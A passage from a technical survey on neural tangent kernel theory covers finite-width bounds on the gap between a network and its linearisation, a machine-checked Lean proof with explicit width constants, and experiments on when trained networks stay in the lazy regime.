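### A one-weight model that attains the bound

Boix-Adserà and Littwin also prove a converse. For any α, T, Lip(Dh) and R₀, there is a smooth model whose gap at time T is at least

min( κ√R₀/5, √R₀/5 ).

The model has a single weight w, which starts at zero, and a single output h(w) = aw + ½bw². The slope is a = 1/√T, the curvature is b = Lip(Dh), and the label is √(2R₀). The linearised model's kernel is a² = 1/T, so at time T its residual has shrunk by exactly a factor of e. The real model's kernel is (a + bw)². It grows as w moves towards the label, so the real model learns faster. By time T/2 both models have covered at least 39 per cent of the distance to the label, and from then on the real model's kernel exceeds 1/T by at least 1.1κ/T. That head start produces the gap. (The last line of the published proof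 drops a factor of κ, but the line before it gives the stated result.)

We can solve the equation for the residual exactly and compare the true gap with both bounds. With T = 100, b = 1 and a label of 1, we get R₀ = ½ and a = 0.1. The linearised model's residual at time T is then 0.368 for every α.

| α | κ | Model's residual | Gap | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.365 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
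| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.341 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.136 | 0.232 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.14 | 2 |

In the lazy rows, the gap is about 0.54κ√R₀, roughly a twelfth to a ninth of the upper bound. It falls tenfold each time α rises tenfold, which matches how both bounds scale with α.

So no bound that depends only on T, α, Lip(Dh) and R₀ can improve on κ√R₀ by more than a constant factor. But the lower bound uses a different model for each T, with its slope chosen so that the model is half-trained at time T, so it doesn't show that the gap for any one model keeps growing in proportion to T. If the model in the second row trains for T = 1,000 instead of 100, both residuals and the gap drop below 0.00005, while the upper bound rises to its cap of 2. With a single weight, the older theorem is no worse than the new one, because there is no slow direction for the new proof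 to exploit. The older theorem gives about 0.12 in the second row.

### Random output signs can cancel the leading error

The converse also does not imply that a two-layer network needs a width of order (T/ε)², because a network's second derivative has a particular structure and most of its effect cancels when the output signs are random.

Training moves unit j by an amount proportional to its output sign aⱼ, times something that does not depend on the sign. The unit's linear contribution to the output therefore has a factor aⱼ² = 1, so the linear contributions add up across units. Its quadratic contribution has a factor aⱼ³ = aⱼ. With random signs, the quadratic contributions largely cancel, and their sum is smaller by a factor of order √m than if all signs were equal. With paired initialisation, the two members of a pair move in opposite directions along the linearised path, and their quadratic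 contributions cancel exactly. The remainder is of order 1/m instead of 1/√m.

In the tanh example from the first section, the linearisation of a hundred identical units with positive output signs was off by 0.037. If half of them have negative signs and move the opposite way, the error is 0.0009. With 10,000 units, the two errors are 0.0036 and 0.000009.

This agrees with the kernel change of nearly order 1/m that Lee and colleagues measured. If the gap also falls as 1/m, making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many units rather than a hundred times. But the argument covers only the rate at fixed data. The constant in front can still grow with n/λ₀, and the cancellation doesn't determine how fast.

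The most explicit result since 2023 for this case also stops at the slower rate. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, train both layers of a two-layer network with a smooth, bounded activation by gradient flow on the squared loss. They bound the squared gap between the network and its linearisation on any given input, averaged over the random starting weights, by a sum of two terms of order

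log m / (λ₀³ m d) and d (1 + T⁸) / (λ₀^r m^(r/4)),

where r is a constant of at least 5 that can be made larger for wide networks. The gap itself is thus of order √(log m / m), as long as T grows no faster than a power of m. The first term comes from typical starting weights and does not depend on time. The second comes from rare bad draws, for which the proof has no lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Because this is an average over all draws, the bad ones count too, whereas most theorems set them aside with probability δ.

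Mosig García and colleagues do not know whether the T⁸ is necessary. They expect the first term to improve, because at the start of training the squared distance between the network's output distribution and its Gaussian limit falls as 1/m². The cancellation above suggests the same rate for the squared gap.

### ReLU, other losses and finite steps

The theorems in both papers require a second derivative, so they do not cover ReLU networks. Boix-Adserà and Littwin suggest adapting a lemma by Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu, which shows that a wide ReLU network is almost linear near its starting weights. Li and colleagues use a bound of this kind, in which a network of width m has a Taylor error of order D^(4/3)/m^(1/6) at distance D from the start. The bound on the distance travelled does not depend on smoothness, so one can set D to order √T. Keeping the Taylor error below ε then takes a width of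 order T⁴/ε⁶. With T = n/λ₀, this has the same fourth power as Song and Yang's bound. This width controls only the Taylor error, and a bound on the difference between the weights of the network and those of its separately trained linearisation would still need a proof. Mosig García and colleagues conjecture from numerical experiments that their result also holds for ReLU.

Boix-Adserà and Littwin ask whether an α that grows polynomially with T is enough for losses such as cross-entropy, without assumptions about conditioning. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that with plain cross-entropy, the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network does not stay near its infinite-width limit for all time, however large the finite width. If the kernel did stay near that limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive and the weights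 would have to grow without bound, which is incompatible with a nearly constant kernel. So any guarantee for plain cross-entropy must weaken as T grows.

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* removes the time limit by adding a penalty to the objective, equal to ½β times the squared distance of the weights from their starting values. The total objective never rises above the starting loss R₀, so the weights can move at most √(2R₀/β), and the paper's bound from the first section holds for cross-entropy too. Without the penalty, the bound still holds if every class has a positive target probability, as with label smoothing, because the outputs that minimise the loss are then finite. The weights may move further when β is smaller, and the theorem does not specify how its constant depends on β or n, so it does not give a required width.

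Both bounds are for gradient flow. The asymptotic theorem of Lee and colleagues covers gradient descent if the step size is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the extreme eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix. Larger steps are common in practice and often improve predictions on new data, as Boix-Adserà and Littwin point out, but with them the linearisation can fail in ways that do not appear under gradient flow. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies two-layer networks with the 1/√m factor and one-dimensional inputs, trained with finite steps on one example at a time. For ReLU units and a particular asymmetric initialisation, it proves that no unit flips until the network's output is large. Until then, a simple set of equations for the output and the kernel describes training exactly, but the guarantee ends once a spike occurs.

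## A machine-checked bound with every constant written out

Most papers on this subject don't state the constants in their width bounds, so readers have to work them out by hand from the proofs. This is error-prone, and several published proofs contain small mistakes, such as a missing factor of 2 or n. In November 2026, Zhu released a version of the argument written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A Lean theorem must state its hypotheses exactly, so anyone can calculate the width it requires for a given data set.

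Lean proofs already existed for other parts of learning theory. *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) covers empirical processes, the theory behind many bounds on prediction error. People designed the proofs and AI agents carried them out. Zhu also used AI assistance, and knows of no earlier machine-checked proof that training converges for a finite-width network in the lazy regime.

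### The theorem

The network has the usual factor 1/√m, so the output scale α is 1. (Zhu writes m for the sample size and p for the width.) Each unit has a bias, but training changes only the hidden and output weights. The activation must be smooth and bounded, with a bounded slope that does not change too fast. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but ReLU does not. Paired initialisation makes the starting output zero.

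With both layers training, the kernel matrix has two parts:

Hᵢₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ [ σ(zᵢ)σ(zₖ) + aⱼ² σ′(zᵢ)σ′(zₖ)(xᵢ · xₖ) ],

where zᵢ is the weighted sum of unit j on input i, including the bias. The theorem assumes that λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width version of this matrix, is positive. The Lean code does not prove this for any particular distribution of starting weights.

For tanh and inputs of length one, the theorem has two width conditions. The concentration condition, leaving out one much smaller term, is

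m ≥ 256 (n²/λ₀²) ln(8n/δ),

and the drift condition is

m > 451,584 n³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴.

If both hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ gradient flow has exactly one solution, and the residuals satisfy ‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ₀t/2)‖y‖². The guaranteed rate is half that of Du and colleagues because this proof allows the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to fall to λ₀/4, while theirs keeps it at or above λ₀/2.

Informal proofs usually assume that gradient flow has a solution and that the set of good starting weights has a well-defined probability, but Zhu had to prove both. Lean's mathematical library also lacked the matrix Bernstein inequality, which the concentration step needs, so the project proves that too. The full development is about 76,600 lines long.

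Lean checks the theorem but not what a paper says about it. In the version Zhu first submitted for review, the bound on how far each unit moves was an assumption, and some of the code printed in the paper did not match the real code. The final version proves the movement bound with the same kind of argument by contradiction that Du and colleagues used.

### Where the drift condition comes from

The constant 451,584 is the square of 672, which is the product of three numbers in the Lean definitions. Count the movement of a unit as the change in its output weight or the length of the change in its weight vector, whichever is larger. The theorem bounds this movement by

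R′ = (2/ρ)(M + 2M′X) √n ‖y‖/√m.

Here ρ = λ₀/2 is the lower bound that the concentration condition guarantees on the smallest eigenvalue at the start, M and M′ bound the activation and its slope, and X bounds the length of the inputs. For tanh and inputs of length one, M, M′ and X are all 1, so R′ = 12√n ‖y‖/(λ₀√m).

If no unit moves further than R′, no kernel entry changes by more than 14R′. The 14 is the sum of 2 for the change in the products σσ, 4 for the change in aⱼ², and 8 for the change in the products σ′σ′. The spectral norm of the whole change is then at most 14nR′, and the proof needs this to be less than λ₀/4. Substituting R′ gives

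n × 14 × 12√n ‖y‖/(λ₀√m) < λ₀/4,

which rearranges to

√m > 4 × 14 × 12 × n^(3/2)‖y‖/λ₀² = 672 n^(3/2)‖y‖/λ₀².

For labels of size one, ‖y‖² = n, and squaring gives m > 4.5 × 10⁵ n⁴/λ₀⁴. This bound has the same powers of n and λ₀ as Song and Yang's bound for ReLU.

Zhu evaluated both conditions on ten draws of 16 inputs in 8 dimensions and ten draws of 32 inputs in 16 dimensions. The inputs were random points on the unit sphere, with Gaussian starting weights, zero biases and δ = 0.01. For each size, the published range runs from the width at the median λ₀ to the width at the smallest λ₀, which was 0.048 for 16 inputs and 0.054 for 32. The published concentration widths imply medians of about 0.0587 and 0.0826, which can be used to check the drift widths separately.

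| Inputs | λ₀ | Constants | n⁴ | 1/λ₀⁴ | Product | Published width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 16, median | 0.0587 | 4.5 × 10⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| n = 16, smallest | 0.048 | 4.5 × 10⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁵ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| n = 32, median | 0.0826 | 4.5 × 10⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| n = 32, smallest | 0.054 | 4.5 × 10⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

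The small differences in the last two columns come from rounding λ₀, which the formula raises to the fourth power. For 16 inputs, the constants, the sample size and λ₀ each contribute about five of the fifteen orders of magnitude. To guarantee a fit to 16 numbers with 8-dimensional inputs, the bound requires 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units, and a network of that size would take up about 90 petabytes.

Much of the constant is avoidable. At the required width no unit moves by more than λ₀/(56n), or about 0.00007 for 16 inputs, but the numbers 14 and 12 allow for output weights that double from 1 to 2. If the output weights stay close to 1, the 14 becomes 6. The factor M + 2M′X, which is 3 for tanh, becomes 1, because a unit's movement is the larger of its two changes and not their sum. And at 10¹⁵ units the starting kernel is almost exactly equal to its infinite-width limit, so ρ could be very nearly λ₀ instead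 of λ₀/2. Since √m is proportional to 1/ρ², this alone reduces the width by a factor of 16. Together these changes give

m > 576 n³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴,

which is 784 times smaller than the condition in the theorem, and close to the 652 n³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴ that the same kind of argument gives for ReLU. For 16 inputs this is still about 3 × 10¹² units.

### What the failure probability and the labels do

The failure probability δ appears only in the concentration condition, inside a logarithm. The rest of the proof is deterministic once the starting kernel is well conditioned. The slope of tanh changes smoothly, so the bound of 14R′ on the change in a kernel entry holds for every draw of the starting weights, and paired initialisation makes the starting residual exactly −y. In the theorem of Du and colleagues, δ enters the drift condition because the number of ReLU units that start close to switching is random.

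The length of the label vector, by contrast, appears only in the drift condition. The table shows both effects for 16 inputs with λ₀ = 0.0587.

| δ | Size of labels | Concentration condition | Drift condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 6.2 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 10 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹³ |

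The network has to satisfy both conditions, so the stricter one sets the width, and in practice a smaller δ doesn't require a wider network. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units, the concentration condition holds even for a δ of about e^(−130,000,000).

The labels would have to shrink to about 0.00027 for the drift condition to stop being the larger of the two. An output scale α of about 3,700 would have the same effect with labels of size one.

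### A sharper variance term

The concentration condition relies on the matrix Bernstein inequality, which Tropp (2026), in *Applied Random Matrix Theory*, calls perhaps the most productive single tool for studying random matrices. Let S be a sum of independent random symmetric n by n matrices, each with mean zero and spectral norm at most B. Then

P(‖S‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n exp( −(t²/2) / (v + Bt/3) ),

where v, the variance term, is the spectral norm of the sum of the expected squares of the matrices. (The Lean version has 4n in place of 2n, which makes little difference inside a logarithm.)

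A common shortcut replaces the variance term v with B² times the number of matrices, which is never smaller than v. The Lean version of the inequality requires the user to supply the variance term, which made the choice between the two visible, and Zhu compared them. Zhu acknowledges that the sharper term is classical. Zhu's contribution is to measure how much looser the shortcut makes the bound for tangent kernels.

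Let A be the n by n matrix that a random unit and its copy each contribute to the kernel. The shortcut uses 4n² as the variance term for one pair, while the sharper version uses the spectral norm of E[A²]. A single A can be large, but in a direction that varies from unit to unit, so the average of A² is much smaller in any fixed direction.

How much smaller the sharper variance term is depends on the data. For tanh and inputs of length one, the norm of A is at most n, because each diagonal entry equals u + (1 − u)² with u = tanh²(z), which never exceeds 1. Zhu uses the bound 2n, so the shortcut's 4n² could be n² without any new inequality. Since A has no negative eigenvalues, the sharper variance term is at most n times the largest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. For well-spread inputs, that eigenvalue is a modest constant and the variance term grows like n. If all the inputs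 point in nearly the same direction, the eigenvalue is of order n and the sharper term is smaller than the shortcut's by only a constant factor.

Zhu estimated the widths by simulation for δ = 0.01. He kept the inputs fixed in each estimate, because also averaging over them would make the saving look several times larger than it is for a given data set. The top rows give widths for a deviation t = 0.3 between H(0) and its infinite-width limit, and the bottom rows give widths for t = λ₀/2.

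| | n = 16, d = 8 | n = 32, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance term, shortcut | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Variance term, sharper (median) | 19.7 | 33.6 |
| Width at t = 0.3, shortcut | 400,108 | 1,724,321 |
| Width at t = 0.3, sharper | 7,499 to 11,225 | 14,244 to 18,263 |
| Saving at t = 0.3 | 36 to 53 times | 94 to 121 times |
| Width at t = λ₀/2, shortcut | 3.3 × 10⁷ to 6.1 × 10⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁸ |
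| Width at t = λ₀/2, sharper | 5.5 × 10⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁶ |

The widths of about 7,500 to 18,000 are easy to build but too small for the theorem. A deviation of 0.3 is several times λ₀, so a kernel matrix that close to its limit could still be singular. The theorem's training guarantee needs a deviation of about λ₀/2 or less, which takes roughly half a million to two million units even with the sharper variance term.

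The theorem's own concentration condition requires an even larger width, 1.8 × 10⁸ to 2.7 × 10⁸ units for 16 inputs and 3.9 × 10⁸ to 9.0 × 10⁸ for 32. It uses the shortcut, and it also applies the inequality separately to the two parts of the kernel, allowing each a deviation of only λ₀/4. Halving the allowed deviation multiplies the required width by four.

Subtracting the mean of A before squaring tightens the sharper term further, lowering the median widths at t = 0.3 from about 8,900 to 4,100 for 16 inputs and from about 16,800 to 10,700 for 32. But Tropp also shows that the expected size of ‖S‖ is at least of order √v, so a bound on the deviation of the whole matrix can improve by little more than logarithmic factors.

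The proof only requires the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) to be at least λ₀/2, though, and the earlier matrix Chernoff bound gives that at a width of 16(n/λ₀) ln(n/δ). This is about 32,000 to 39,000 units for the 16-input data and 50,000 to 77,000 for the 32-input data, less than a tenth of the width the sharper Bernstein bound requires at the same deviation.

None of these savings changes the width the theorem requires. The drift condition demands a width more than ten million times larger than the concentration condition does, and it contains no variance term. It takes the smallest eigenvalue at the start as given and limits how far training can lower it. Zhu has not yet built the sharper variance term into the main theorem, and doing so would leave the requirement for 16 inputs at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units.

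### Measuring movement by unit or by total length

The main theorem is about fitting the labels. A separate Lean result bounds the distance between the network and its first-order expansion, both evaluated at the trained weights. It uses Taylor's theorem, which bounds the error by half the largest second derivative times the square of the distance the weights have moved. The second derivative and the distance both depend on the norm used to measure changes in the weights, which informal proofs often don't specify.

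If the size of a change is the largest movement of any single unit, a step that moves every unit by 1 at the same time has size 1. Zhu considers such a step, starting from zero weights, in which every output weight rises by 1 and every weight vector moves by 1 in the direction of the input. Each of the m units contributes 2/√m to the second derivative, all with the same sign, so the total is 2√m. The √m error estimate in the first section comes from this calculation and assumes that units move by a distance of order one.

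The same step has Euclidean length √(2m), so the second derivative per unit of squared Euclidean length is 2√m/(2m) = 1/√m. For a network of 10,000 units, the second derivative in this direction is 2√m = 200 by the first measure and 1/√m = 0.01 by the Euclidean one.

Zhu proves in Lean that for tanh and inputs of length one, the Euclidean second derivative is at most (a_max + 2)/√m, where a_max is the largest size of any output weight. An argument from Chizat and colleagues bounds the Euclidean distance the weights move, independently of the width. Together these give a Taylor error of order 1/√m. The Lean result assumes that the residuals decay exponentially, which the main theorem proves. Zhu has not yet joined the two results because the main theorem measures movement unit by unit.

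The contrast between √m and 1/√m overstates the difference between the two measures. With the bound R′ from the main theorem, and output weights of at most 2, the unit-by-unit estimate of the Taylor error is

½ × 4√m × R′² = 288 n‖y‖²/(λ₀²√m),

which also falls as 1/√m. The Euclidean estimate is smaller, however. While the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/4, the path of the weights is at most 2‖y‖/√λ₀ long, so the error is at most

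½ × (4/√m) × 4‖y‖²/λ₀ = 8‖y‖²/(λ₀√m).

The unit-by-unit estimate is 36n/λ₀ times the Euclidean estimate, or about 9,800 times for 16 inputs. With 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units and labels of size one, the unit-by-unit estimate bounds the error by 0.43, and the Euclidean estimate bounds it by 0.00004. The unit-by-unit estimate is looser because it allows for every unit moving the maximum distance at once.

The choice of measure also seems to explain most of the drift condition. The method that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi used for smooth activations follows the Euclidean length of the path. It needs 4L‖y‖ ≤ s², where s is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian at the start and L is the most that the Jacobian can change per unit of distance. Here s² is at least λ₀/2 by the concentration condition. By the second-derivative bound, each of the n rows of the Jacobian changes by at most 4/√m per unit of distance,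 so L is at most 4√(n/m). The requirement becomes

m ≥ 1,024 n‖y‖²/λ₀².

At this width no output weight moves by more than 0.25, so the assumption that output weights stay below 2 holds. For 16 inputs and labels of size one, the condition requires about 7.6 × 10⁷ units, compared with 2.5 × 10¹⁵ in the theorem, but the residuals are guaranteed to decay only half as fast.

With this drift condition, the concentration condition would set the required width, at 1.8 × 10⁸ units. Replacing the shortcut with the sharper variance term, or using the matrix Chernoff bound, would reduce that to the 7.6 × 10⁷ units that drift requires. This is still far too many for 16 examples, but a network of that size with 8-dimensional inputs takes up less than three gigabytes.

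## What trained networks show at widths from hundreds to ten million

For 16 examples, Zhu's theorem requires about 10¹⁵ units, and the tighter argument at the end of the previous section still requires tens of millions. Experimenters have trained or probed networks of up to ten million units, but most have used a few hundred or a few thousand. Their results are hard to compare because some experiments track the kernel, some track the gap between a network and its linearisation, and many record only whether the network fits its data.

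### Sixteen points and ten million units

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, checked the conditions of a convergence theorem one by one on a network small enough to allow it. The theorem, by Guodong Zhang, James Martens and Roger Grosse, covers natural gradient descent, which rescales each step so that all components of the residual shrink at about the same rate. It needs the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the starting kernel H(0) to be positive. It also needs the Jacobian J to be stable. At every point within a distance

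ρ = 3‖r(0)‖/√λ_min

of the starting weights, J must differ from its starting value by at most √λ_min/6 in spectral norm.

Wenger and colleagues drew 16 inputs at random from the unit square, gave them labels from a noisy sine wave, and scaled the inputs to length one. They trained only the hidden weights of the usual two-layer ReLU network. λ_min rose sharply at a width of about 500 units.

That is about where one would expect it. After scaling, the inputs lie on a quarter of a circle, and the closest two of 16 such points are typically about 0.005 radians apart. A random ReLU unit switches on or off between two inputs separated by an angle θ with probability θ/π, which is about one unit in 600 here. Without such a unit, λ_min is at most about θ²/4, or 6 × 10⁻⁶. One such unit can raise it more than a hundredfold, to nearly 0.001. The theorem's condition for this step is a width of order n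 log(n/δ)/λ₀, which is about 150,000 for these data with δ = 0.01 and the constant set to one.

The Jacobian stability condition, however, failed at every width up to 10⁷. The theorem requires the ratio 3‖J − J(0)‖/√λ_min to be at most 1/2, but it stayed above 1/2 when Wenger and colleagues computed it using three random starts and five random perturbations of length exactly ρ.

The reason is that the change in a ReLU network's Jacobian shrinks very slowly as width grows. Wenger and colleagues give the rate as m^(−1/6), so halving the change takes 64 times as many units, and reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many. As in the earlier analysis of ReLU networks, this rate is for the worst perturbation of a given length.

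A random perturbation changes J somewhat less. It spreads its length evenly over all 2m weights, so each weighted sum changes by about ρ/√(2m), and a fraction of about ρ/(π√(2m)) of the units flip on a given input. Each row of J then changes by the square root of that fraction, so the change falls as m^(−1/4). For these data λ₀ is at most about 0.0008 and ‖r(0)‖ is about 4, so ρ is at least about 420. At 10⁷ units, roughly 3 per cent of the units would flip on each input, and the ratio would be at least 18. Reducing it to 1/2 would take about 2 × 10¹³ units.

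The theorem guarantees convergence at a width of order n⁴/(λ₀⁴δ³), which is about 10²³ here with δ = 0.01, so the failure at 10⁷ units does not contradict it.

It also does not show that training leaves the linearisation. The stability condition is sufficient for fast convergence but not necessary, and it has to hold at every point of the ball, whereas training follows one path. The ball is also larger than the linearised network needs. To fit the labels, that network's weights move by √(r(0)ᵀH(0)⁻¹r(0)), which is at most ‖r(0)‖/√λ_min, or a third of ρ. Wenger and colleagues did not need to train the network for this test, and comparing the trained network directly with its linearisation would be a different experiment.

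In the same test, fully connected ReLU networks with three and five layers also had a well-conditioned kernel from about 500 units. The stability ratio dropped sharply at that width but stayed well above 1/2. For a ten-layer residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was many orders of magnitude too large at every computationally feasible width, and it increased with the number of images.

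### Networks that track their linearisation

In 2019, Lee and colleagues directly compared the training of real networks with that of their linearisations. Their main example was a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes with the squared loss and a small step size. They calculated the linearised network's path from the starting kernel. The two networks' outputs on individual images, a sample of their individual weights, and their training and test loss curves all agreed closely.

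The result shows that linearised training can happen at a width people can build, but it is weaker evidence of how narrow a network could be and still train this way. With 3,072 numbers per image, the network has about 23 million weights, or 90,000 for each training example.

Lee and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, and its linearisation, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the two stayed close in loss and accuracy. This setting is well outside what the finite-width theorems cover. They kept the step sizes small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation, which matters a lot.

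*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2020) reports less favourable results. It compares LeNet, a small convolutional network, with its linearisation on MNIST, using the same starting weights and batches. At the standard width, the outputs separated immediately. They were still far apart at three and five times that width, and grew more alike as the width increased further. The step size was 0.1 with momentum of 0.9, much closer to ordinary practice than the small steps Lee and colleagues used.

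A search for work up to December 2026 found no experiment that measures the smallest width at which a two-layer network tracks its linearisation to a fixed error, and how that width grows with n. The closest results are in the supplement to Lee and colleagues' paper. They trained fully connected networks of various widths on between 32 and 4,096 examples, and plotted the final root-mean-square gap between each network and its linearisation. The gap fell with width and rose with the number of examples. They concluded that a wider network can offset a larger data set, but did not work out how much wider it must be.

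*Weak Correlations as the Underlying Principle for Linearization of Gradient-Based Learning Systems* (2024) trained networks of different widths and their linearisations on MNIST, and measured the gap between their outputs over the whole test set. It tried five ways of scaling the step size with the width m, from a constant step to one proportional to 1/m. The gap fell more slowly with width than the paper's theory predicts. A slower fall means that reducing the gap takes more width. If the gap fell as m^(−1/4) where a theory predicts m^(−1/2), for example, halving it would take 16 times as many units instead of 4. A slower fall also makes the required width depend more steeply on n, because if the gap grows as nᵖ and falls as m^(−q), the width needed for a fixed gap grows as n^(p/q).

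The paper suggests that the two models may stay close at small widths because they learn the same data, which would hide the expected scaling in a run of finite length. This is plausible, because two networks that both classify nearly every digit correctly cannot be very far apart on most of them. For the same reason, a small final gap is weak evidence of lazy training, and the gap halfway through training would be more informative.

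The loss function matters too. Lee and colleagues found that with cross-entropy, a modest early gap between network and linearisation can become large later because some outputs keep growing. Widening the network postponed this. Yu and colleagues tested the case their theorem describes, using three hidden layers of 2,000 units and only six training points, or more than 300 units per layer for every point. The points were spaced around a circle with alternating labels. The outputs diverged at all six and the kernel kept changing. In the experiments in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, even a small value of the weight penalty described earlier prevented this.

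### Test error and the square root of the width

In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) asked when a finite network starts to predict worse than an infinitely wide one. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 177 to 1,000 units to learn polynomials of inputs on a sphere, using full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss. They subtracted each network's output at initialisation, and varied the width, the sample size and the output scale α. For each setting they trained 400 networks, pairing each of 20 training sets with each of 20 random initialisations.

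At small n, networks in the lazy regime had test error close to that of the infinite-width kernel. As n grew, they did worse than the kernel. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights removed most of the extra error, so most of it came from the random initialisation. Atanasov and colleagues defined the onset of the finite-width effect as the sample size at which averaging removes half of the test error. This sample size grew roughly as √m.

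The exponent comes from balancing two errors. For this task, the test error of the infinite-width kernel falls as 1/n². Random initialisation adds an error of order 1/m, because the entries of H(0) fluctuate with a variance of that order. The two errors are equal when n is about √m. With constants set to one, that means about 32 examples for 1,000 units, or a million units for 1,000 examples.

The rule therefore depends on how fast the kernel's error falls with n. If the error falls as n^(−β), the same balance puts the onset at n ≈ m^(1/β), or m ≈ n^β. In the earlier example of early stopping with one-dimensional inputs, the error falls as n^(−2/3), which gives m ≈ n^(2/3), or 464 units for 10,000 examples. This is the width in Nguyen and Mücke's bound without the logarithms. In both cases the width has to be about one over the desired error, so the effects of finite width appear at smaller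 n when the target is easier to learn.

This measurement compares a network with the infinite-width kernel rather than with its own linearisation. At large α, the starting and final kernels were close even for networks of a few hundred units, so those networks were nearly linear in their weights. They still did worse than the infinite-width kernel, as did kernel regression with their H(0). The √m onset therefore concerns the gap between H(0) and the infinite-width kernel, which the concentration condition controls.

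Wenger and colleagues also found that the predictions of a three-layer network with 128 units per layer differed greatly from those of its infinite-width limit, and that making the network ten times wider did not reduce the difference much.

In networks with a small α, the kernel changed during training and became better aligned with the target. These networks predicted better than the infinite-width kernel over an intermediate range of n, and their onset came later. At every α and width that Atanasov and colleagues tried, kernel regression with the final trained kernel had nearly the same test error as the network. So a linear model may describe a network well even after the network has left its starting linearisation, but that model's features come from training and can't be computed beforehand.

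### A wider network can need a smaller step

Theorems for gradient flow don't involve a step size, but step size became an issue in the experiments of *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025). Aich, Aich and Wade trained networks of different widths on 11,982 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8. Each network had four hidden layers with softplus activation and was trained for 250 steps of full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss. They tracked the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on 100 fixed images. The table gives their eigenvalues converted to those of the undivided kernel matrix.

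| Width | Step size | Step size × width | Smallest eigenvalue at the start | Fall during training | Total weight movement | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.128 | 2.2 | 3% | 0.15 | 0.066 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.256 | 4.2 | at most 22% | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.512 | 7.9 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.049 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.024 | 14.8 | 83% | 1.87 | 0.065 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.512 | 14.8 | 26% | 0.16 | 0.053 |

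In these runs, the widest network moved farthest from its initialisation, although lazy training should become more accurate with width. Halving that network's step size reduced the movement by a factor of 12.

The explanation is mostly how the network is scaled. Aich and colleagues used a standard initialisation without the factor 1/√m, which makes the kernel grow in proportion to the width. The smallest eigenvalue in the table does nearly double with each doubling of m. Lee and colleagues showed that the step size then has to shrink as 1/m to give the same training as in the 1/√m network, so doubling the width at a fixed step size is like doubling the step. The third column of the table shows this, and the two runs with a product of 0.512 behave almost alike although one network is twice as wide.

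The linearised model diverges when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue, but a real network can move to a region where its kernel is smaller and continue training. This probably happened at 1,024 units. At 512 units the weights oscillated for about the first 15 steps, which suggests that this run was already close to the limit. The table has only one random seed per width, so it can't show how sharp the boundary is.

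The run that left the lazy regime still trained to a final loss of 0.065, about the same as that of the 128-unit network, whose smallest eigenvalue hardly changed.

Increasing depth can also take a network out of the lazy regime. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of layers L and the number of channels C in convolutional networks. The starting kernel's variation between random draws grew with L/C for critical initialisations, at which differences between inputs neither shrink nor grow from layer to layer, and for chaotic ones, at which they grow. It stayed small for ordered initialisations, at which differences shrink. The kernel's rotation during training generally increased with L/C in all three cases. A network can therefore start with a kernel very close to its limit and still drift away from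 it. The two-layer theorems also separate concentration at initialisation from drift during training.

### Features that move in very wide networks

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how far the activations of the last hidden layer moved from their starting values, rather than measuring the kernel. They trained ReLU networks of widths 10,000 and 30,000, apparently with two hidden layers, on part of the text data set text8.

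| | 10,000 units | 30,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Total movement of the layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest movement of one unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |
| Root-mean-square movement per unit | 0.049 | 0.061 |

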